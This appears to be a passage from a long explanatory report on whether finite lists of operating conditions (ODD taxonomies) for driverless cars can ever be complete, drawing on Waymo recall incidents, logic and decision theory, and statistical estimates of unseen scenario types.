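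In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said the defect occurs on faster roads. If Waymo had tested floods only on slower streets, the combination of flooding and faster roads would have been untested, but the filing doesn't show whether that was the case. Until it could improve the car, Waymo in effect narrowed the ODD by using weather data and maps to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood.

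**Closed freeway lanes.** Roadworks are in PAS 1883, the six-layer model and almost every other list. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two reasons: some cars failed to recognize the construction zone, and some gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

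Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway trips. According to Rivers, its cars then entered closed lanes eleven more times between 1 October and 9 November. A day later, another Waymo car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide.

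**Fireworks.** On 4 July 2026, an empty Waymo in San Francisco reportedly drove over a small firework and caught fire (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1583*). Another Waymo drove through exploding fireworks, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Malfunction During San Francisco July 4th* (2026). Nobody was hurt. PAS 1883, Koopman and Fratrik's list and Czarnecki's catalogue all omit fireworks, although Americans set them off every 4 July. The closest entries in Czarnecki's catalogue are probably "mass event" and the general entries for foreign objects.

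| Incident | PAS 1883:2020 | What the company's account indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Hoses and power lines, 2023 | No entry | Unclear |
| School buses, 2025–26 | Too coarse | Known condition; the car failed anyway |
| Dark traffic lights, 2025 | Too coarse, and no entry for remote workload | Known condition, on a larger scale than before |
| Flooded road, 2026 | Listed | Known condition; the car failed anyway |
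| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Listed | Known condition; the car failed anyway |
| Fireworks, 2026 | No entry | Unclear |

Judged by PAS 1883 alone, four of the six incidents point to a gap in the list. But by Waymo's account, it already knew about the condition in each of the four incidents it explained, and in three of those the car responded badly. A longer public list would probably not have prevented those three.

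The three cases also don't count against the taxonomies. An entry for flooded roads reminds a developer to consider floods, but it doesn't ensure that the car will stop for one. The fireworks and the hoses are better evidence that the taxonomies are incomplete, but they are weak evidence of what the companies themselves had overlooked.

Six hand-picked incidents can't provide rates either. Twelve police citations for passing school buses don't give a rate without the number of buses for which Waymo's cars waited correctly. For the power cut, Waymo published the number of dark signals its cars crossed but not the number of times a car waited too long. Its overall safety record doesn't provide these rates. Rivers cites the company's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but a fleet could achieve that and still be worse than people at stopping for school buses.

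The selection also favours hazards with familiar names, because journalists and regulators can easily recognize a school bus or a flood and group similar cases. A familiar name may hide a dimension missing from the lists. Waymo's cars sometimes "failed to recognize" a construction zone, perhaps because of the spacing of the cones, the angle of the headlights or something that no list contains. Similarly, an investigator could file a crash in the icy cut-in under "cut-ins", which every company tests, and never record the ice.

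## Can a finite list of dimensions be complete?

PAS 1883 omits fire hoses, and Czarnecki's much longer catalogue omits fireworks. Anyone can add the missing items, but the extended lists may still have gaps. Whether such additions could ever make a list complete depends first on what "complete" means.

### Three meanings of "complete"

A list of dimensions is absolutely complete if it names every way driving situations can differ. It is relatively complete if it deals with every entry in a stated reference, such as a published taxonomy. It is sufficient if it captures every difference that matters for one system in one use, except those whose risk people are willing to accept.

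Coverage is the share of a list that tests or data have reached. A team can raise its coverage by running more tests, but this doesn't change what is on the list. The table applies all four terms to the small motorway ODD used earlier, which had rules for road type, tunnels, rain and speed.

| Term | Question | Small motorway ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute completeness | Does the list name every feature that can vary? | No |
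| Relative completeness | Does it deal with every entry in the reference? | Yes for its own four-attribute taxonomy, no for PAS 1883 |
| Sufficiency | Does it capture every difference that matters to this system? | No, if the system would drive over a fire hose |
| Coverage | How much of the list have tests reached? | Depends on the tests |

In the OpenODD concept paper, ASAM ruled out absolute completeness because roads are an open context, an environment that nobody can fully specify before a system goes into use. ASAM held that the ontology behind an ODD can never be exhaustive, so it accepted only relative completeness, meaning that each ODD must place every attribute in that ontology inside or outside its boundary. Relative completeness guarantees little, since even a blank ODD has it through its mode, which settles every attribute.

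According to ASAM, PAS 1883 states that a list of attributes can never be exhaustive. The scope of PAS 1883 only describes the taxonomy as a minimum that can be extended, which leaves open whether enough extensions could complete it.

Poddey, Brade and colleagues at the car parts supplier Bosch argue in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) that public roads have infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, and that new ones can appear after a system's release. A finite list of dimensions can still cover infinitely many possibilities. For example, the gap between two cars is a single dimension with infinitely many values. The stronger reason to doubt that a list can be complete is that nobody has a rule for generating all the characteristics of public roads, as the number line provides for gaps.

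Poddey and colleagues concluded that a model of the world can be complete and correct enough only for a certain purpose in a given context. Their goal was to avoid unreasonable risk rather than all risk. Connected Places Catapult gave the example of an asteroid landing on a highway. A reasonable regulator is unlikely to require every car to detect this as a departure from its ODD. A list that omits asteroids is therefore not absolutely complete, but it may still be enough for its purpose.

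### Two situations with the same description

The case against completeness can be written as three premises.

1. A finite list of attributes, each with finitely many classes, sorts all driving situations into finitely many types.
2. For some driving system, two situations of the same type differ in whether the system fails.
3. A list is complete for a system only if situations of the same type never differ in this way.

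The list is therefore incomplete for that system. Let *d*(*s*) be the type of situation *s* and *f*(*s*) its outcome, pass or fail. The list is complete for the system if the type alone determines the outcome, meaning that some function *g* exists such that *f*(*s*) = *g*(*d*(*s*)) for every *s*.

The first premise is arithmetic. Twenty attributes with five classes each give 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, types, which is still a finite number. The third premise is a definition. Only the second is empirical, and Volvo's experience with kangaroos supports it. A kangaroo standing 30 m ahead and one in mid-hop at the same distance are both "animals", but Volvo's system misjudged the distance only when the kangaroo was in mid-hop.

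Recording measured quantities doesn't make the list complete. If a team records exact rainfall instead of a rain class, there are infinitely many types and the first premise no longer holds. The argument still works, though, because two situations can share every recorded value and differ in something unrecorded. Some differences in results within a type come from coarse classes. If a system fails above 6 mm/h, it will pass some tests in "moderate rain" and fail others, and the team can fix the list by splitting the class. Other differences are due to chance. If sensor noise makes a car stop too late in one run out of 1,000 of exactly the same situation, no dimension is missing, so strictly speaking *f* should be a failure rate.

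How much the argument proves depends on how general the second premise is. For any list, an engineer could surely build a car that responds to something the list omits, such as a car that brakes whenever it sees a red front door. Nobody would do this on purpose, but software that learns from examples can acquire odd dependencies by accident. The Tesla that weaved near an ordinary bridge in Zheng's neighbourhood may have had one.

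The argument supports the claim that each finite list fails for some system, but not the much stronger claim that there is a single system for which every finite list fails.

Regulators need to know whether every list short enough to use leaves out something important to the cars that companies deploy. Examples can show that particular lists do, but concluding that all future lists will too is an induction. The evidence for it is fairly good. Czarnecki, for example, found most of his hazardous conditions only after a careful first round of deduction. But his catalogue doesn't show how many more remain undiscovered, or whether those are common enough to matter.

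### Adding "other", or listing outcomes

The easiest objection is that an "other" class makes any list exhaustive, since every object on the road is a vehicle, a person, an animal or something else. Such a list is still not complete in the sense of the third premise, because a car may handle one "other" object safely and fail with the next. Testers also have to decide for themselves whether to put a boulder, a sofa or a fire hose in the simulator, and one run with a boulder then counts as having covered "other".

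A cleverer version lists outcomes instead of causes. It appears in economic research on unforeseen contingencies, which are possibilities people do not think of when they make a decision. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) describes Peter Fishburn's proposal to define the possible states of the world by what each available action would lead to. Suppose a car can brake, swerve or carry on, and each action either causes harm or does not. There are then 2³ = 8 states, and every situation belongs to exactly one of them, including situations with objects nobody has thought of.

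This list is finite and complete by construction, and it has some practical value. Poddey and colleagues recommend starting development from unacceptable losses and dangerous system states, independently of any technical design, and think engineers can argue that a list of these is complete. "The car hits an object in its lane" covers hoses, boulders and elephants. But a tester cannot build a simulation from that description, because it doesn't specify which objects to put in the lane.

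### Listing everything the sensors receive

Another objection is that the car's software responds only to readings from its sensors. Digital sensors have finitely many possible readings, so a list of them all would be finite and complete.

Suppose an 8-megapixel camera records 24 bits per pixel. One frame then has 192 million bits, and the number of possible frames, 2 to the power of 192 million, has about 58 million digits. The camera frames, the other sensor readings, the stored history and any random numbers the program draws together determine every command the software gives. A complete finite list therefore exists in principle for the software's decisions, and the stronger reading of the argument is false.

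The list is useless for planning tests because almost all the frames are random noise that no road would produce. To pick out the realistic ones, a tester needs classes such as "wet motorway at dusk" or "hose across the lane", and the original question was whether such classes can be listed completely. The frames also don't fully determine whether the car crashes. Black ice and wet asphalt can look identical to a camera, so the software may give the same braking command on both, but the car stops in time only on the asphalt. Predicting the crash also requires a description of the tyres and the road.

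### Shrinking the domain

A company can also make the problem smaller by restricting where the car drives. If it draws a boundary around a district, any road feature that doesn't occur there is outside the ODD. Connected Places Catapult pointed out that such a geofence specifies the physical roads but not the weather or roadworks. The roads inside it also change, so the ODD should state which changes are allowed.

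The same organization argued that a Level 4 ODD should contain only conditions that can be predicted before the vehicle commits to entering them. For example, a company can restrict its cars to daylight because it knows when the sun sets. But it cannot reasonably include multi-lane highways and exclude being overtaken on them, because another driver may overtake at any moment.

So narrowing the ODD works best where an operator controls what gets in. An airport train in its own tunnel, with doors along the platform, comes close to a closed context. Its engineers don't need a list of animals because the walls keep animals out. Operators don't have that control on public streets, even inspected ones, where a house fire can lead to fire hoses on the road.

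### New sensors and new surroundings

Relevance also depends on how the car works. According to Poddey and colleagues, nobody can fully describe a system's purpose, surroundings or technical design without describing the other two. In their example, metal structures may matter to a car with radar. Heat radiation may be irrelevant to a car without heat sensors, unless it disturbs some other component.

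If engineers add a thermal camera to find pedestrians at night, the temperature of the background becomes a relevant dimension. On a warm evening, a person's clothes may be almost as warm as the wall behind them, which makes the person hard to see in the image. The wall's temperature varied before the engineers fitted the camera, but testers had no reason to record it.

The differences that matter depend on the car, so a single list for all cars is harder to write, but the maker of a particular car can safely ignore many differences. Poddey and colleagues suggest examining ready-made components such as radar units early in development, to find out what their designers assumed about the surroundings, and then adding the features those assumptions involve to the model. A software update can also change which differences matter, as Waymo's August 2025 update did with waiting school buses, although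 the buses and the sensors had not changed.

Shakeri notes that new classes, properties and attributes may also emerge in the operational domain over time, as electric scooters did in Germany. A claim that a list is sufficient can therefore become false even if nobody edits the list, so it needs a date and a software version.

### Tests with the same gaps as the list

Poddey and colleagues explain why testing often doesn't expose what a list leaves out. Engineers usually derive their tests from the same simplified picture of the world that they used to design the car, and they interpret the results with it too. If that picture omits ice, so do the tests, and the car passes. Poddey and colleagues call the result a misleading argument and consider it worse than missing evidence, because the passed tests seem to support a false assumption.

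They also explain that such gaps are hard to repair late in development because each stage refines the output of the one before. If a team leaves friction out of the requirements, finer parameters for speed and distance will not bring it back. The team has to return to the requirements and redo the later stages.

Poddey and colleagues propose writing down the assumptions behind the design and having the running system check them. For example, a car could compare its actual deceleration with the deceleration its software predicted, and report any large difference. This could reveal ice even if no test had varied friction. But it works only for assumptions that someone has written down. For the rest, they say, only observing the real world can help, and a representative sample of an open context is hard to obtain.

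### Closed worlds, open worlds and a leaking boat

Logicians have two standard ways to treat missing information. Under the closed-world assumption, anything not known to be true counts as false. People read train timetables this way, assuming there is no 9.15 train if none is listed. Under the open-world assumption, anything not known to be true or false stays unknown.

In a simulator, a hose that is missing from the scenario file does not exist. On a real road, a hose that is missing from the car's list of detected objects may still be there, and software that treats the list as complete will drive on. Distinguishing between these closed-world and open-world assumptions helps engineers see where they have treated "not detected" as "not there". But both assumptions apply only to statements that the vocabulary can express, so if it has no word for hoses, neither will lead anyone to ask about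 them.

(The two ODD modes are a different pair of defaults. A restrictive ODD forbids the roads it doesn't mention but doesn't deny that they exist.)

The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs to succeed. The AI pioneer John McCarthy illustrated it in *Circumscription* (1980) with the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Anyone can think of further requirements, and a rule that included them all would be almost impossible to apply.

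McCarthy imagined giving an "inventive dunce" a well-known puzzle about crossing a river by boat. The dunce suggests walking to a bridge. Told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat may leak, or that a sea monster may swallow it. The puzzle's text rules out none of this, and each time an idea is banned, he comes up with another.

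McCarthy's solution was a formal rule for jumping to conclusions, called circumscription. A program assumes that a boat works unless something prevents it, and that the only things preventing it are those that follow from the known facts. If someone later adds a leak to those facts, the program withdraws the conclusion that the boat works. In ordinary logic, extra facts never cancel a valid conclusion. The method needs a general category for "something wrong with the boat", which is much like the category "other". McCarthy thought such a category was useful because it lets a person ask whether missing oars are the only thing wrong.

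He called the results conjectures because they are correct only if the known facts include all the relevant ones. A safety report would do well to treat its conclusions the same way. The claim "The car passed every listed test, so it is safe" combines evidence with a conjecture that nothing unlisted matters. Stating that conjecture shows what new fact would overturn the conclusion, although circumscription cannot supply that fact.

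### Events that resist description

In 1964, US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart conceded that he might never be able to define hard-core pornography, but added, "I know it when I see it". *Undescribable Events* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2003) uses this as an example of something people recognize on sight but cannot define in advance. Safety engineers may have a similar problem with dangerous objects on the road.

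In their model, each state of the world has an infinite series of yes-or-no features, and a contract can mention only finitely many. They construct an event *Z*, neither certain nor impossible, for which

*P*(*Z* | *A*) = *P*(*Z*)

for every finite description *A* that has a positive probability. In other words, however many features the contract mentions, they give no information about whether *Z* will happen. One way to construct such an event is to toss a coin for each state to decide whether it belongs to *Z*. Two people who want to insure each other against *Z* then can't do better than having no contract at all.

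If a car's failures behaved like *Z*, making the list longer would be pointless. But Al-Najjar and colleagues also prove that a model needs two unusual features to produce this result. One is a set of states that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The other is a kind of probability that breaks the standard rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. In their model, each state has probability zero, but all the states together have probability one. They contrast this with earlier work by Anderlini and Felli, which used a continuous range of states and ordinary probability. In that work, the parties lost almost nothing by limiting their contracts to finite descriptions, provided that small changes in the terms had small effects.

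Engineers use ordinary probability, so this earlier result is probably the better guide to driving. It suggests that for any one system and any error rate above zero, some finite list is good enough. This limits the case against completeness, because even if a finite list always misses something, the omissions can in principle be as rare as anyone likes.

But the guarantee depends on the language already having a word for every feature, and it sets no limit on the length of the list. Adding dimensions may also fail to improve a list's predictions until the list is complete. Suppose a system fails whenever an odd number of 20 independent features are present, each with a probability of one half. A list of 19 of them predicts failures no better than a coin toss, and adding the twentieth makes the predictions perfect. Real cars are unlikely to fail in this way, but dimensions do combine, as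 the gap and friction do in the icy cut-in.

### Possibilities nobody considered

Al-Najjar and colleagues assume that people understand an event and its probability but cannot describe it. Dekel and colleagues discuss the case where people haven't thought of the event, which they insist differs from giving it a probability of zero. An engineer who has considered fire hoses and ruled them out learns nothing from being told that one may or may not lie across the road, but if she has never considered them, the same remark can change her test plan. Unforeseen events don't have to be exotic. People could often have thought of them with more time, which is a reason to show a draft list to many readers.

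A developer can admit that its list of dimensions has gaps without being able to name one. Dekel and colleagues propose that a person may likewise know that something has escaped him but never which particular event it is. Standard models of knowledge leave out this kind of unawareness because they assume that the person has in mind every possibility the analyst describes. In Dekel and colleagues' example, a basketball fan knows that he has forgotten how Vancouver did against Sacramento, but if it has never occurred to him that the American league might put a team in Toulouse, he doesn't know that he is ignorant of that possibility.

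If the probabilities that a safety case assigns to its listed scenarios add up to 100%, none is left for unlisted scenarios, so the calculation implicitly assumes that the list is complete. McCarthy made a related objection to using probabilities for the boat in his river-crossing puzzle. He argued that people settle on the normal interpretation of a puzzle before they consider sea monsters at all, let alone how likely they are.

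Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot account for a hose when one does appear, because it only revises the probabilities of possibilities already under consideration. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) generalizes the rule so that revised beliefs can cover more possibilities than the original ones. This helps revise a risk estimate after a discovery, but it doesn't help predict what the next discovery will be.

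Decision theory is more useful for judging which gaps are harmful. In another of Dekel and colleagues' examples, someone chooses between buying an umbrella, saving the money and investing it in Haiti, but considers only whether it will rain. A revolution would turn the investment's gain of 10 into a loss of 100, but it wouldn't affect the results of the other two choices, so overlooking it is harmless for those. A shuttle that travels at 10 km/h, takes half a second to react and brakes at 3 m/s² stops within about 2.7 m. It can stop for anything it detects in its lane, so its makers need to distinguish between far fewer kinds of objects than the makers of a car driving at 120 km/h. They still have to consider what happens when the shuttle stops in front of a fire engine.

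Dekel and colleagues also mention a commuter choosing a route to work. Roadworks, ambulances and countless other things affect the journey, and she has thought of only a few. This does no harm as long as she has a good estimate of how long each route takes. Similarly, a developer with a good estimate of how often its car crashes on a given route could manage without a full list of causes, as long as the route, the traffic and the software stay the same.

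## Estimating how much a list leaves out

A developer can try to estimate how often its cars will meet something new, even though it can't count the dimensions missing from its list without knowing what they are. Several research groups have attempted such estimates with drone footage, test drives and the statistics that biologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to find.

### 21,840 combinations and a fire hose

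The simplest measure is the share of a list's combinations that tests or recordings have reached. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) classifies a scenario by which yes-or-no features it has, so *n* independent features give 2ⁿ classes. With three features, a database that contains only one of the eight classes has a coverage of 12.5%.

The classes in PAS 1883 multiply much faster. Suppose a team varies the type of road (7 classes), the surface condition (8, counting a surface with none of the listed conditions), rain (6, counting no rain), wind (13) and the type of intersection (5). The number of combinations is

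7 × 8 × 6 × 13 × 5 = 21,840.

Some of these combinations are impossible, such as a motorway with a crossroads, but most are not. Schuldt and colleagues propose testing every pair of values instead, which takes far fewer tests. Each of the 13 wind classes has to occur with each of the 8 surface conditions, which takes at least 13 × 8 = 104 tests, and the same tests can cover many of the other pairs.

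Suppose the simulator never contains a fire hose. The presence of a hose is one more yes-or-no dimension, and adding it to the list doubles the number of combinations to 43,680. A team that ran all 21,840 combinations on the original list would report 100% coverage, although it had tested only half of the longer list. If the original list left out ten such dimensions, the team would have tested about 0.1% of the combinations on a list that included them. It would still report 100%, because it divides by the number of combinations on its own list.

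Once somebody has thought of the hose, the team can test it in pairs with every other listed value without any extra runs. They put a hose in roughly half of the existing tests, chosen so that every listed value occurs both with and without one. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* rules out testing every full combination of values, and estimates that even a less demanding target requires around ten times as many scenarios as developers can feasibly simulate.

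Researchers can measure coverage against recordings of real traffic instead of the list of combinations, but somebody still has to label the recordings. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, ask whether scenarios collected from driving data cover all relevant aspects of an ODD. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, object that this approach relies on tags experts choose in advance, so it can't detect a scenario for which no tag exists.

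### Looking for a second that fits nowhere

One way around this is to search recordings for moments that the categories cannot describe. *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein, 2024) makes such a search part of a formal argument, drawn in goal-structured notation, a type of diagram from safety engineering. The top goal, "the scenario concept is complete", splits into subgoals, which split again until each is small enough to support with evidence. At each step, the researchers state a counter-hypothesis, for example that the categories of traffic are incomplete, and try to confirm it. If they succeed, the concept or the argument needs repair.

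The evidence can come from knowledge as well as data. For instance, a radar cannot detect colours, so a list for a system that uses only radar can leave out colour.

Their example concept divides a drive into junctions, roundabouts and stretches of street, then describes each with the six layers. It describes traffic using base scenarios similar to those in the motorway study by Weber and colleagues. To look for gaps in these scenarios, the researchers used inD, a set of drone recordings that contains 13,499 paths of road users at four urban intersections in Germany. Their software found 59,253 instances of base scenarios, with at least one in every second of the recordings. Each rule had to describe something specific, because a category such as "non-vehicle" would have covered anything unforeseen.

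This is a fair test of the categories of movement, but the sample is small. If each path counts as an independent trial, finding no misfits among 13,499 is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with about one road user in 4,500 doing something that fits no category. A busy junction can have that many road users in a day. The test also counts a second of recording as covered if one base scenario fits it, even if something else happens at the same time. Glasmacher and colleagues described the recordings as far from complete for any reasonable ODD and used them to demonstrate the method.

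The result also assumes that the imagined driving system responds only to the paths of moving objects, that perception plays no part, and that the six layers can describe every element of a scenario. The researchers justified the last assumption by calling it the state of the art, but Scholtes and colleagues had left perception to future work when they revised the layers. Under these assumptions, low sun or a glass façade cannot count as a counterexample. Neither can a driver waving a pedestrian across the road, since the system responds only to the pedestrian's path.

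### Curves that level off

Glasmacher and colleagues also plotted the number of different base scenario types found against the amount of data. Such a saturation curve rises steeply at first, because almost everything is new, and flattens as new recordings increasingly resemble earlier ones. Their curves flattened clearly, both for scenario types and for single parameters such as an object's starting speed, although some needed much more data than others.

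A flat curve is reassuring, but a developer needs to know how it continues. JHP's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), a German reliability consultancy's report on a research project, describes a way to turn the falling rate of discovery into an estimated rate of unknown scenarios. It uses the Crow-AMSAA model, which engineers normally apply to the failures they find while improving a product. In the model's usual form, the expected number of discoveries after *t* hours is

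*N*(*t*) = λ*t*^β,

and a β below 1 means that discoveries are becoming rarer.

Suppose a team finds 100 types of scenario in the first 1,000 hours and 200 by hour 4,000. If the count follows a power law, *N*(*t*) ∝ *t*^β, then β is ½, because four times the driving has doubled the count. The current rate is β*N*/*t*, or one new type every 40 hours. But a curve that approaches a fixed maximum, *N*(*t*) = *M*(1 − e^(−*ct*)), can pass through the same two points, with *M* at about 219. By hour 16,000, the power law predicts 400 types and the second curve predicts 219. At hour 2,000 they differ by only 13 types, so the team could easily choose the wrong one. An estimate for the next few hundred hours is therefore much more reliable than an estimate of the final total.

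### Waiting for one more type

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) calculated how many recordings a team would need to see every scenario type, without guessing the total number of types. They used the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets of football stickers someone has to buy to complete an album. Each recorded scenario is a sticker, and each scenario type is a space in the album. To allow for unknown types, they added one hypothetical type with a chosen frequency *p* and included it among the types the team had to see.

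If all the known types are common, the hypothetical one determines how many recordings are needed. As in the earlier calculation for fatal crashes, the chance of missing it falls to 5% after about 3/*p* independent recordings. For a type that makes up one scenario in 1,000, this is about 3,000. Hauer and colleagues' simulations gave 2,991 for a list of 15 types and 3,001 for a list of 45.

In one of the researchers' examples, a fictional team has 50,000 recordings of 45 types. The team needed 46,561 recordings to be 99% sure of seeing a type with a frequency of one in 10,000, so the researchers conclude with 99% probability that no such type is missing. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the calculation shows only that if one such type existed, the recordings would very probably include it. It doesn't give the probability that none is missing.

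The conclusion also depends on the chosen frequency. For a type that makes up one scenario in 100,000, the same team would need 512,982 recordings. A fleet that goes through a million scenarios a day would meet that type about ten times. Hauer and colleagues acknowledged that the frequency is hard to choose in advance.

Roßberg and colleagues applied the method to motorway traffic. They cut the highD drone recordings into three-second scenarios, each with the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, and trained a neural network to sort them into categories that it derived itself. They built three catalogues of 64, 128 and 253 categories. The table shows how many scenarios each catalogue would need for 95% confidence.

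| Frequency of the hypothetical type | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The figures are approximate because the researchers ran 100,000 simulated collections instead of the trillions their precision rule required. This probably explains why the last row doesn't rise steadily.

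Roßberg and colleagues trained the network on 9,841 scenarios. According to the table, that is enough for the 64 categories at the first frequency but too few for every other entry. Whether the recordings are complete therefore depends on how finely the network divides them. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the number of types hardly matters, although Roßberg and colleagues thought the two results conflicted. Finer division creates rarer categories, and the collector has to wait for the rarest. The figure of 29,986 is roughly three times 9,841, which suggests that the rarest of the 128 categories contained a single scenario. Hauer and colleagues saw the same effect in a fictional city with many very rare types, which needed 46,007 recordings instead of about 3,000.

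Two features of the study make its numbers hard to apply to a real road. The researchers balanced the data so that lane changes to the left, lane changes to the right and staying in lane each made up about a third. If cars on the road change lanes in 10% of three-second clips, a lane-change category that accounts for one in 1,000 scenarios in the balanced data would account for about one in 6,700 on the road. The network also assigns each scenario to the nearest category, however distant, so it cannot identify scenarios that fit none of them. The error in reconstructing scenarios from their categories was about ten times higher for scenarios outside the training set, even though these came from the same motorways.

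### Scenarios seen only once

The coupon-collector method covers one missing type at a time. Suppose 1,000 types are missing, each with a frequency of one in a million. Each is far below a threshold of one in 10,000, but together they make up 0.1% of traffic. Statisticians call this combined frequency the missing mass.

The usual way to estimate it goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, whose work, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), arose from the attempt to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. Their estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, *f*₁, divided by the number of observations, *n*. If 12 of 10,000 recorded scenarios are the only ones of their type, then

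*f*₁ / *n* = 12 / 10,000 = 0.12%

of future scenarios will be of unseen types, or 1,200 in a million.

This works because a scenario drawn at random from the 10,000 can stand in for the next one. If the drawn scenario had come last, its type would have been new only if none of the other 9,999 shared it, which is true of 12 scenarios. The chance of a new type is therefore 12 in 10,000, and it is nearly the same for the next scenario. With only 12 such cases, the estimate is rough, and the true share could easily be 50% lower or higher.

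*Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios* (Celin, 2019), a master's thesis written with the Dutch research organization TNO, applied estimates of this kind to data from 20 people who drove a car around a fixed route near Amersfoort. Celin divided the road around the car into 12 cells and defined each scenario class by which cells contained another vehicle. With at most six other vehicles, there are 2,510 possible arrangements. The 23,412 recorded scenes contained 616 of these arrangements, 163 of them only once.

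The recordings therefore include only 25% of the possible arrangements, but the Good–Turing estimate of the share of future scenes with an unrecorded arrangement is 163 / 23,412, or 0.7%. The figures differ because most of the missing arrangements have five or six vehicles around the car, which was rare on this route. A team needs the 0.7% figure to judge how often its car will meet a new arrangement, but the 25% figure is more useful for planning simulations.

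Celin also tried three formulas from biology that estimate the total number of classes from how often each class occurs. They gave 1,182, 1,812 and 4,494. The estimates were close together only for scenes with at most three vehicles, where the recordings already contained 294 of the 299 arrangements and the formulas gave between 295 and 307.

The missing mass shrinks slowly when frequencies are heavy-tailed, meaning that many types are each very rare. If discoveries follow the curve with β = ½ from the earlier example, the missing mass is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. Reducing it from 0.12% to 0.012% would then take a million recordings instead of 10,000, and reducing it by another factor of ten would take 100 million.

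The estimate also depends on how the analyst groups scenarios into types. If each of the 12 scenarios that are the only examples of their types is merged into a broader existing type, *f*₁ and the estimate both drop to zero without any new data. A type seen only once is also not well tested, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples, not just those with none.

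### Repeated checks, similar drives and new traffic

A team will probably recalculate the estimate as it drives and stop when the result is low enough. This makes the team more likely to stop when the estimate happens to be below the true value. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit that stays valid however often testers check it. The limit covers only unseen kinds of failure, so harmless novelties don't count.

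In a test on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, with 538 categories of failure, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, and it shows how many rare kinds of failure there can be. The limit also counts all failures equally, whether a scratched bumper or a pedestrian's death.

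In their basic form, all these methods assume that observations are independent, but consecutive clips from one drive are not. If a fallen tree appears in 40 clips from the same morning, its type counts as seen 40 times rather than once, although the team met only one tree. Counting drives instead of clips is safer. If the 10,000 scenarios came from 100 drives, and 30 types occurred in only one drive each, the team should expect 30 / 100 = 0.3 new types in the next drive, or one every three or four drives. Treating the clips as independent would give only 0.12 scenarios of an unseen type per drive.

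Even separate drives can be too similar to show what a list leaves out. Hauer and colleagues warned that driving more in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. Celin's 20 drivers all used the same 46 km route, so a 21st driver on that route would probably find little new, while a driver in Rotterdam might find a great deal.

Li and colleagues' method can correct for a difference between testing and later use if the tester knows how much more or less common each task will become. A company could apply the same correction if it deliberately drove more at night than its customers will. But the correction works only if every later task had some chance of appearing in the tests, so it can't account for encounters with a vehicle that first goes on sale next year. Glasmacher and colleagues recommended regular comparisons with new data, because new kinds of road user can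 make a complete concept incomplete.

### Features that no recording contains

These corrections don't help with features that the sensors or labels never captured. Celin's team recorded only by day and in dry weather, so rain and darkness are missing from every scene, and a reader couldn't tell that from the count of 163 single arrangements. The grid also ends 15 m ahead of the car. In the icy cut-in, the other car pulls in 20 m ahead, so Celin's method would record an empty lane and no ice.

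Suppose half of 10,000 recorded cut-ins happened on ice, but the data contain only positions and speeds, so icy and dry cut-ins get the same labels. As recordings accumulate, the saturation curve still flattens and the Good–Turing estimate still approaches zero, because the estimate covers only unseen types that can be distinguished using the recorded data. A friction sensor might reveal the ice, as might public videos like those in Czarnecki's catalogue.

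One partial check within the data is to look for scenarios with the same label but different outcomes. Roßberg and colleagues did something close to this when they tested how well the network could predict whether a car would change lanes. It was right for 85 to 90% of the scenarios in each group, and to their surprise, 253 categories did no better than 64. If the only problem had been that the categories were too coarse, dividing them more finely should have helped. The remaining errors may come from something missing from the position and speed data, such as an indicator light, from chance, or from a weakness of the network.

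Poddey and colleagues propose a similar check, which compares a car's actual deceleration with the predicted one, but it can reveal ice only after the car has braked on it.

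## How standards and regulators use lists they know to be incomplete

Driverless cars already carry passengers, so regulators have to approve or reject them using incomplete lists. Standards bodies and governments ask developers to keep extending their lists, require cars to detect when they leave their ODD, and make manufacturers responsible for hazards that the official lists omit.

### How a new condition gets onto a list

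ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a fault, calls for developers to search for unknown hazardous scenarios before release and to monitor their vehicles in the field afterwards. It includes some example hazards, but Czarnecki points out that these are limited and that the standard has no systematic method for finding others.

Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, a developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The standard supplies a long list of prompts that the safety case must answer. But its drafters could write prompts only for things they had thought of, and Czarnecki notes that UL 4600 concentrates on hazards within the system and on the assurance process, not on everything that can happen on a road.

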